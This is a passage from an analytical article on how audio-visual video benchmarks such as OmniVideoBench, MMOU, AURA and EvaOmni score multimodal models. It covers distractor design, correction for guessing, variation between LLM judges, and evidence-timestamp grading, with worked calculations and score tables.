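If each wrong option changes a different detail of the correct one, the correct option has the most in common with the others, and a model could find it just by comparing them. Changing the same detail in every wrong option removes this clue. For example, if the options are a man on a stage playing the violin, cello, flute or harp, any two differ only in the instrument, so all four are equally similar.

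The poster question from *OmniVideoBench* follows this pattern, because its options differ only in which wall they name. The question about Steven and the young man doesn't, because all three distractors mention cookies and the correct option, giving his girlfriend a surprise, does not. Counting main words, the correct answer differs from every distractor by six or seven, while the distractors differ from one another by only three or four. A model could pick the odd one out, although Gemini 2.0 Flash wrongly chose a cookie option.

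The rule also gives all differences equal weight. A viola and a lorry are both two units away from a violin, but only the viola would make a good distractor for a question about a string instrument. Equal distances can remove a clue from the wording, but they do not guarantee equally plausible options.

### Ten options in MMOU

Each MMOU question has nine distractors. Four refer to real things in the video but get a person, a time or an action wrong. Goel and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to generate the other five, which describe things that do not occur in the video.

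The invented options are meant to catch a model that guesses without watching the video, so the instructions called for answers that seem plausible from the question alone. But they may make elimination easier for a model that has watched it. A model that recognises the main people and objects can reject an option about something that never appears, even if it cannot tell who did what or when. Rejecting all five invented options raises its chance of guessing correctly from 10% to 20%.

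The errors that Goel and colleagues analysed fit this explanation. If models chose wrong options at random, 44% of their errors would be options based on the video, but the shares were 84% for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, 91% for Qwen3-Omni and 77% for OmniVinci. Goel and colleagues take this as evidence that the models watch the video and that superficial elimination does not work. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the second does not follow, because the models seldom chose the invented options. An analysis of errors by text-only models would show whether the wording alone is enough to reject those options.

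In the main test set of 15,000 questions, "None of the above" replaces the correct answer in 2,000 questions and a wrong option in another 2,000. This should stop a model from simply picking the option that looks best, but it also makes "None of the above" correct half the time it appears. A model that chose it whenever it appeared, and guessed at random on the other 11,000 questions, would get about 3,100 right, or 20.7%, which is about twice the official chance level, without using the video. On the smaller set of 5,000 questions, where the phrase appears 500 times, the same strategy gives 14%.

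"None of the above" probably also explains why the last option is correct so often. If it always came last, the last option would be correct in about 3,100 questions and each of the others in about 1,320. The actual counts are 2,940 and about 1,340.

Because Goel and colleagues shuffle the options five times and take the most frequent choice, a model that always picks the first option scores only at chance. The procedure can also raise scores. If a model chooses the right answer 40% of the time on every question and spreads its errors evenly over the nine distractors, the most frequent choice is correct 63% of the time, assuming the five attempts are independent and ties are broken at random. Real models are more consistent from one attempt to the next, so the gain is probably smaller. Goel and colleagues also tried several prompts for each model and reported the best result, which also tends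 to raise scores.

### Correcting for guessing

Because the chance level differs so much, the same accuracy can mean very different things on two benchmarks. The same correction as for EvaOmni and MMOU puts scores on a common scale:

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

The result is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect score.

OmniVideoBench's published examples have four options, MMOU has ten, and the AVHBench judgement tasks have two possible answers. The corresponding chance levels are 25%, 10% and 50%. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model from 2025, the calculations are:

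- OmniVideoBench: (29.3 − 25) / 75 = 5.7%
- MMOU: (31.3 − 10) / 90 = 23.7%
- AVHBench: (74.7 − 50) / 50 = 49.4%

Qwen2.5-Omni's raw scores on OmniVideoBench and MMOU are two points apart, but its scores corrected for guessing differ by 18 points. The model was barely better than chance on OmniVideoBench and clearly better than chance on MMOU.

The table repeats the calculation for three newer models, using the scores in *WeMM-Video*. Each cell gives accuracy followed by the corrected score, in percent. WeMM-Video-35B-A3B is the paper's own 2026 model, shown here using step-by-step reasoning. The MMOU column is for the smaller test set, on which models tend to score higher, so its scores are not directly comparable with the 31.3% above.

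| Model | OmniVideoBench | MMOU, smaller set | AVHBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B-Instruct | 45.4 → 27.2 | 60.5 → 56.1 | 74.5 → 49.0 |
| WeMM-Video-35B-A3B | 55.3 → 40.4 | 74.5 → 71.7 | 80.0 → 60.0 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 63.3 → 51.1 | 84.7 → 83.0 | 78.5 → 57.0 |

WeMM-Video's raw score is higher on AVHBench than on MMOU, but its corrected score is lower. After correction, it leads Qwen2.5-Omni by 35 points on OmniVideoBench and 11 on AVHBench, so AVHBench scores changed much less than OmniVideoBench scores between 2025 and 2026. AVHBench scores have room to rise, since the people tested in AVI-Bench scored between 95% and 99.5% on the same kinds of task.

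The correction keeps models within one benchmark in the same order but widens the differences between them, by a factor of 1.11 with ten options, 1.33 with four and 2 with two. Errors grow by the same factor. Qwen2.5-Omni's corrected score of 5.7% on OmniVideoBench has a margin of error of about 3.8 points, so its true value could be between 2% and 9.5%. Score differences caused by how researchers run a test also grow. *OmniVideoBench* reports 55.1% for Gemini 3.0 Flash, eight points less than *WeMM-Video* reports, and the gap is 11 points after correction.

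### When guesses are informed

The formula gives too much credit to a model that can rule out some of the options. Suppose a model can always narrow a ten-option question down to two, but then has to guess. It scores 50% on average, which the formula corrects to 44%, as if the model could answer almost half the questions without guessing.

The error counts from MMOU allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. In the main test set, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B chose a video-based wrong option 8,673 times, or about 2,170 times for each of the four. It chose each of the five invented options about 330 times. If guesses land on the correct option about as often as on each video-based wrong option, roughly 2,170 of the model's 4,695 correct answers were luck. By this estimate, it knew the answers to about 17% of the questions, compared with 23.7% by the standard formula.

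The error can be much larger in a fixed-vocabulary test. Li, Wei and colleagues trained a network that received only the questions, not the clips. It still scored 53% after correction for a chance level of 1/42, because it had learned which answers were common.

Misleading options can push a model's score below chance. Correcting for guessing then gives a negative number, which cannot be the share of answers the model knows. For example, on the OmniVideoBench questions that the StepFun-Audio Team kept after filtering, Qwen3-VL's score falls from 2.1% to −31% after correction.

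A better baseline is the score of the same model, or one trained in the same way, when it receives only the text. For the full network on Music-AVQA, replacing the 2.4% baseline with the question-only version's 54.1% lowers the corrected score from 71% to 38%. The 38% is closer to what sound and picture added, but it is still an estimate, because a model given the clip may ignore clues in the wording that it would use without the clip.

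## Free-form answers and answers with evidence timestamps

A model can get some multiple-choice questions right by eliminating options and guessing. Researchers can remove the options and ask for a free-form answer, but then a person or another model has to grade the text. They can also keep the options and ask the model for the timestamps of the sounds and images that support its choice. These answers are easy to grade, but annotators first have to find and timestamp the evidence for every question.

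### OmniVideoBench without its options

*OmniVideoBench* also tested models without answer options to find out whether multiple choice overstates what they can do. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 41.5% to 27.1%, and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B from 29.3% to 17.3%. The paper notes that open-ended questions rule out random guessing and clues from the wording of the options.

Guessing alone can explain the whole drop. The table also shows the multiple-choice scores after the usual correction for guessing, which assumes a 25% chance level. All values are percentages.

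| Model | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, corrected | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41.5 | 22.0 | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 29.3 | 5.7 | 17.3 |

The corrected scores are lower than the open-ended ones, by 5 points for Gemini and almost 12 for Qwen. They should have been higher if the options had helped the models beyond giving them a chance to guess. Gemini's difference is close to the margin of error, but Qwen's is well outside it and needs an explanation.

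The two tests may have used different questions. The team had a language model pick out questions that make no sense without options, such as those beginning "Which of the following". The open-ended scores, 27.06% and 17.25%, don't correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 1,000, so the open-ended set was probably smaller. It may also have been easier.

Lenient grading is another. The paper does not specify who graded the answers or by what rule. In the question about Steven and the young man, the official answer is that he will give his girlfriend a surprise. If a model detected the ring box and answered "propose to his girlfriend", one grader might accept this and another might reject it.

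The wrong options may also mislead models into doing worse than random guessing. If models always pick the right option when they can answer a question without seeing the options, their multiple-choice scores imply that Qwen2.5-Omni picked the right option on only 15% of the remaining questions and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 20%, both below the 25% expected from guessing. In the question about Steven, for example, Gemini chose a wrong option about a cookie. If this happens often, the correction for guessing subtracts too much.

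The paper also reports a relative drop of more than 14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it lists no open-ended score for that model. The figure matches Gemini 2.0 Flash's drop of 14.4 percentage points, which is a relative drop of 35%.

### How much the judge matters

To test grading directly, Hu and colleagues ran two models on EvaOmni's questions without answer options and had two different language models judge the answers. The table gives accuracy in percent.

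| Model | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, corrected | Open-ended, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as judge | Open-ended, Qwen3.8-Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 56.8 | 42.4 | 45.0 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | 58.2 | 44.3 | 48.9 | 43.8 |

Changing the judge changed the two models' scores by 7.3 and 5.1 points. Both models scored above their corrected multiple-choice results with DeepSeek as judge and below them with Qwen. Lenient grading could therefore explain a gap like Gemini's on OmniVideoBench, though Qwen2.5-Omni's gap of almost 12 points probably also has other causes.

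Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash ranked first with both judges, leading by 6.1 points with the judge from its own model family and by 3.9 points with DeepSeek. The larger lead may reflect a slight bias toward a related model's style, but the 2.2-point difference is too small to tell.

### MMOU's four-part grade

Goel and colleagues had GPT-5 grade open-ended answers to MMOU's questions. The judge does not watch the video. It receives the question, the official answer, the model's answer and a detailed written description of the video's sound and pictures. It then gives four grades from 1 to 5:

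- Correctness: does the answer agree with the official one?
- Completeness: does it include all the key points?
- Faithfulness: does it avoid claims that neither the official answer nor the description supports?
- Clarity: is it easy to understand and to the point?

Correctness makes up half of the overall grade, and the other three share the rest equally:

overall = 0.5 × correctness + (0.5 / 3) × (completeness + faithfulness + clarity)

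The table gives the grades for all eight models, with their multiple-choice accuracy in percent for comparison. The two Qwen-VL models received only pictures, and Audio Flamingo 3 received only sound.

| Model | Multiple choice | Correctness | Completeness | Faithfulness | Clarity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.2 | 3.71 | 3.86 | 3.80 | 4.62 | 3.90 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B-Instruct | 46.0 | 2.27 | 2.34 | 3.36 | 4.62 | 2.86 |
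| Qwen3-Omni-30B-Thinking | 19.4 | 2.31 | 2.55 | 2.45 | 4.05 | 2.66 |
| OmniVinci | 24.7 | 2.06 | 2.17 | 3.06 | 4.40 | 2.64 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 17.7 | 1.77 | 1.86 | 2.99 | 4.03 | 2.37 |
| Gemma 3n | 30.7 | 1.71 | 1.92 | 2.48 | 4.15 | 2.28 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.2 | 1.53 | 1.64 | 2.63 | 3.83 | 2.12 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 36.1 | 1.30 | 1.41 | 2.06 | 3.18 | 1.76 |

The correctness grade is a better guide to what a model understood than the overall grade, which makes weak models look better than they are. Audio Flamingo 3 averages 1.77 for correctness, where 1 means completely wrong and 2 largely wrong, but its overall grade is 2.37 because its answers are easy to read and contain relatively little invented content. The other three grades add 0.60 to its result and only 0.19 to Gemini 2.5 Pro's. A clear reply that made no unsupported claims but got nothing right could score 1, 1, 5 and 5, for an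 overall grade of 2.33, which is higher than three of the eight models scored.

The models rank very differently on free-form correctness than on multiple-choice accuracy. The rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.14, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Qwen3-VL-8B has the third-highest accuracy with options and the lowest correctness without them. The options probably account for much of its multiple-choice score, since a text-only model scored 37.5% on the same questions.

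Qwen3-Omni's Thinking version shows the opposite pattern. It scored less than half as much as the Instruct version on multiple-choice questions, but its free-form answers were about as accurate. A real difference in understanding should appear in both formats, so the Thinking version more likely failed to state its choice in a form that the scoring software could recognise.

Open-ended questions also give better evidence that MMOU requires both sound and pictures. In a separate test, Goel and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro sound alone, pictures alone and both together. With answer options, it scored 35.1%, 39.9% and 57.5%, or 28%, 33% and 53% after correcting for guessing. The two corrected single-input scores add up to more than the combined score. Without options, its grades were 1.99, 2.20 and 3.74 on a scale that starts at 1. Sound alone therefore earned 0.99 points above the minimum,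 pictures alone 1.20 and both together 2.74, which is more than the sum of the other two. Each input alone probably contributes even less than these points, because even a poor answer gets some credit for clarity.

### Do models know answers that they cannot write?

Goel and colleagues took the questions on which a model's free-form answer scored below 2 for correctness and measured how often the model chose the right option when the same questions were multiple choice. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 21.1% of the time, Qwen3-Omni-Thinking 13.5% and OmniVinci 12.9%, compared with 10% by chance, since each question had ten options. Goel and colleagues suggest that models may have the right answer but express it poorly, and that multiple choice may overestimate understanding.

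Gemini's 21.1% is clearly above chance, but elimination could produce it without any hidden knowledge. A model would be right 20% of the time if it rejected the five options about things that never happen in the video and guessed among the rest. The other two models barely beat random guessing.

These cases also make up little of Gemini's total score. Given its average correctness of 3.71, at most 32% of its answers could have received the lowest grade. If 32% did, getting 21.1% of them right with options would contribute only 6.8 points to its accuracy of 64.2%. This comparison leaves out partly correct answers, on which options could have a larger effect.

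### Partial credit for several steps

A single grade cannot show whether a model failed at the start of a problem or at the last step. Chen and colleagues therefore made 250 of the 1,250 combined questions in UNO-Bench multi-step and open-ended. Experts split each problem into sub-questions that build on one another and divided 10 points among them by importance. The model receives all the sub-questions at once and answers them in order.

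In an invented example, a clip shows someone packing for a trip. The sub-questions might be which item the speaker has forgotten (3 points), where it is in the room (3 points), and what the speaker has to move to reach it (4 points). A model that identifies the item from the audio and finds it in the picture but gets the last part wrong earns 6 points, whereas all-or-nothing grading would give it zero.

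Chen and colleagues trained a version of the language model Qwen3-14B to grade the answers. It accepts a number only if it matches exactly, a list only if it is complete, and a short explanation if it contains the main idea. They report 95% accuracy on models and benchmarks it was not trained on. If all the errors went in one direction, they could move a score by about five points, which is more than the gap between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Omni in the table below.

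| Model | Multiple choice (%) | Multiple choice, corrected (%) | Multi-step open-ended (% of points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.9 | 61.2 | 57.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.3 | 39.1 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.9 | 26.5 | 38.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 42.1 | 22.8 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 32.6 | 10.1 | 27.7 |

All nine models in the paper scored lower on the multi-step questions than on multiple choice, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the multi-step format is considerably harder. After correction for guessing, only Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored lower on the multi-step questions. Partial credit probably helps the weaker models, because they can earn points for easy early steps. The two sets also contain different questions, so comparing the scores does not isolate the effect of the format.

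The results by step have a similar problem. Qwen3-Omni scored 18.1 on the first sub-question, 14.2 on the second and 11.4 on later ones, which Chen and colleagues interpret as a decline over long chains of reasoning. But the model's total of 37.1 is higher than any of these numbers, so they must be points earned, not the share of available points. If the experts made later steps worth fewer points, the numbers would fall even if the model did equally well on every step. Dividing each number by the points available for that step would remove this ambiguity.

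### Grading the explanation

A model can also choose the right option and give a bad reason for it. *AURA* (Samakoush Galougah, Raj and colleagues, 2025) describes a question about which instrument an expert performer is playing. The model chose correctly, but its explanation was only that the video shows a piano with black and white keys, with no mention of the player's skill.

AURA has more than 1,600 multiple-choice questions and asks models to explain their answers. If the answer is wrong, the explanation scores zero. If the answer is right, the explanation receives two scores between 0 and 1:

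- Factual consistency is the share of facts in a reference explanation that also appear in the model's explanation. GPT-4o makes the comparison.
- Core inference measures the logic. GPT-4o first removes specific details, such as names and positions, from both explanations. A second model then estimates the probability that the reference logically implies what remains of the model's explanation.

Because wrong answers count as zero, neither average can be higher than accuracy. Dividing either average by accuracy gives the average quality of the explanations for correct answers. The table shows this calculation, in percent, for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on five of the six tasks.

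| Task | Accuracy | Factual consistency | Core inference | Consistency when correct | Inference when correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing a false premise | 92.0 | 68.0 | 61.0 | 74 | 66 |
| Ignoring a similar performer on a split screen | 82.7 | 68.0 | 45.2 | 82 | 55 |
| Cause and effect | 80.0 | 45.5 | 32.3 | 57 | 40 |
| Telling a novice from an expert | 73.0 | 28.6 | 28.0 | 39 | 38 |
| Pitch and timbre | 72.1 | 42.4 | 30.0 | 59 | 42 |

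The paper's abstract puts both explanation scores below 45%, but several of the results are higher. Most tasks show a gap between accuracy and explanation quality, although it is smaller than the raw averages suggest. The gap is widest for telling a novice from an expert, where correct answers often come with explanations that miss most of the facts in the reference.

A model can reason well and still score low. GPT-4o wrote the questions and reference explanations from other models' descriptions of the video, so an error in a description can end up in the reference. An answer may also have more than one good reason. If the reference mentions a violinist's relaxed posture and the model mentions steady rhythm, the model loses points for a valid explanation. It can also lose points for adding a correct step that the reference does not imply.

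Samakoush Galougah and colleagues acknowledge that relying on GPT-4o may introduce bias and makes the results harder to reproduce. All grading of explanations is also limited because the reasoning a model writes may not be how it reached the answer.

### EvaOmni's evidence intervals

EvaOmni doesn't need a judge because models give evidence timestamps instead of explanations. A model must return the letter of its answer and a separate list of time intervals for the evidence in each modality. The benchmark has 392 videos and 1,027 questions. Five doctoral students wrote the questions and marked the start and end of each piece of evidence, separately for sound and pictures. Other members of the group reviewed every question, and about 18% of the original questions did not pass.

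Hu and colleagues combine the answer and the intervals in two scores. In both, *s* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The coverage score counts how many of the marked intervals the model found:

coverage = (*s* / 2) × (audio intervals found / all audio intervals + visual intervals found / all visual intervals)

Any overlap counts as finding an interval, however short. The bottleneck score is much stricter. For each modality, it divides the time that the model's intervals and the annotators' intervals have in common by the total time that either of them covers. This ratio is called intersection over union (IoU), and the score uses the lower of the two:

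bottleneck = *s* × min(audio IoU, visual IoU)

In a hypothetical five-minute video, the audio evidence is a remark from 60 to 70 seconds and the visual evidence is a gesture from 100 to 120 seconds. The model answers correctly and gives 62–72 seconds for the remark and 110–130 seconds for the gesture.

- Sound: the intervals share 8 seconds and together cover 12, so the IoU is 8/12 = 0.67.
- Pictures: the intervals share 10 seconds and together cover 30, so the IoU is 10/30 = 0.33.
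- Coverage is ½ × (1 + 1) = 1, because the model found both pieces.
- The bottleneck score is the lower IoU, 0.33.

The table shows what other responses to the same question would score.

| Response | Coverage | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, intervals as above | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Correct answer, whole video given for both | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Correct answer, right remark but wrong moment for the gesture | 0.50 | 0.00 |
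| Wrong answer, perfect intervals | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A model that gives the whole video as its evidence gets full coverage without locating anything, but its audio IoU is only 10/300, so its bottleneck score is 0.03. Hu and colleagues therefore describe coverage as a lenient measure, and it should be read together with the bottleneck score.

The bottleneck score is not useful for single-input tests. When Hu and colleagues gave MiMo-V2.5 only pictures or only sound, the model scored 0.0% both times. They cite these drops as evidence that both inputs matter, but the instructions for these tests asked for intervals in only one modality, so the lower of the two IoUs was bound to be zero.

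### Accuracy and grounding on EvaOmni

Gemini 3.7 Flash did best of the 24 models on all three measures. The table gives its results and those of some other models, in percent.

| | Accuracy | Coverage | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.8 | 96.0 | 94.3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.4 | 70.8 | 35.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 78.0 | 68.2 | 33.6 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Lite | 70.9 | 64.3 | 27.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 61.4 | 43.0 | 19.1 |
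| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | 58.2 | 45.7 | 14.4 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 56.8 | 48.4 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B-Instruct | 25.2 | 4.0 | 0.4 |

Wrong answers explain only part of the low bottleneck scores. Dividing the scores by accuracy, as with AURA, shows that when Gemini 3.7 Flash answered correctly, it found 89% of the evidence on average, but its lower IoU averaged only 44%. It usually pointed to roughly the right places but was imprecise about where they began and ended. Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash was slightly more accurate than MiMo-V2.5 but located the evidence less well.

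The human bottleneck score is surprisingly high, since dividing it by accuracy gives an average IoU of 97%. The timestamps are in whole seconds, so an error of one second at one end of a ten-second interval lowers the IoU to about 90%. According to Hu and colleagues, the participants were independent of the annotators and could pause and replay the videos. Even so, people rarely agree this closely on which seconds count as evidence, so 94.3% may not be a realistic target for models.

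EvaOmni has three levels. Models must match sounds with pictures in the first, interpret events in the second, and combine several steps or distant pieces of evidence in the third. The table shows Gemini 3.7 Flash's results by level, in percent.

| Level | Questions | Accuracy | Coverage | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Retrieval and grounding | 436 | 85.3 | 84.0 | 49.1 |
| 2: Basic understanding | 438 | 73.6 | 65.3 | 29.2 |
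| 3: Complex reasoning | 153 | 79.1 | 49.1 | 12.3 |

From the second level to the third, accuracy rose by 5.5 points while both grounding scores fell sharply. The rise in accuracy could be due to chance, since the third level has only 153 questions and accuracy rose for just 13 of the 24 models. The fall in grounding was much more consistent, with every model having its lowest coverage and its lowest bottleneck score at the third level, apart from one tie in the bottleneck score.

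Hu and colleagues suggest that part of the evidence may be enough to rule out the wrong options. Suppose a question depends on five clues and two of them contradict every wrong option. A model that noticed only those two would answer correctly despite missing the other three.

The scoring also makes the third level harder. Its long-range questions have evidence at least four minutes apart. If a model marks one long interval around two ten-second clips that start four minutes apart, the interval covers both clips, but its IoU is only 20/250, or 8%. The instructions ask for the shortest possible intervals with only direct evidence, so a model may also leave out an early clue that it used.

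### Does a poor interval prove a lucky answer?

Hu and colleagues counted how often seven models answered correctly and how often both IoU values reached 0.5. Gemini 3.7 Flash met both conditions on 41.8% of questions. On another 38.2%, it answered correctly but at least one IoU was below 0.5.

Most of that 38.2% cannot be random guesses. With four options, random guessing gives about three wrong answers for every correct one. Gemini 3.7 Flash answered about 20% of the questions wrong, so random guessing would produce correct answers to only about 7% of the questions. If the model could always narrow the choice to two options, it would guess correctly as often as wrongly, on about 20% of the questions. That would still leave about 18% of the questions with poor intervals and a correct answer that guessing does not explain.

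This argument is less convincing for weaker models. Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash answered 46.5% of the questions correctly but with poor intervals, and about 42% wrongly. Guessing between two options could account for nearly all of the correct answers with poor intervals.

The share of correct answers counted as "ungrounded" also depends on the IoU threshold. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, it is 32.9% at a threshold of 0.3, 47.8% at 0.5 and 78.2% at 0.7. Hu and colleagues state that these shares are not direct evidence of guessing. A model may understand an event and still misjudge its time. If a sound lasts from 11 to 13 seconds and the model gives 10 to 12, it is off by only one second, but its IoU is 0.33. Evidence may also appear more than once, for example when a person's red coat is visible throughout a scene but the annotators marked only one moment.

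Locating the evidence well does not guarantee understanding it either. When the models located both the audio and the visual evidence well, Gemini 3.7 Flash still chose the wrong option 12.2% of the time and MiMo-V2.5 27.9% of the time.

To test how much accuracy depended on finding the evidence, Hu and colleagues gave two models the full clip along with the annotators' time intervals and descriptions of the evidence. Accuracy rose from 56.8% to 81.6% for MiMo-V2.5 and from 58.2% to 85.1% for Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash. The descriptions also told the models what they should have seen and heard, so the gain reflects help with perception as well as with finding the evidence. The remaining errors point to faulty reasoning or to questions whose marked evidence is insufficient.
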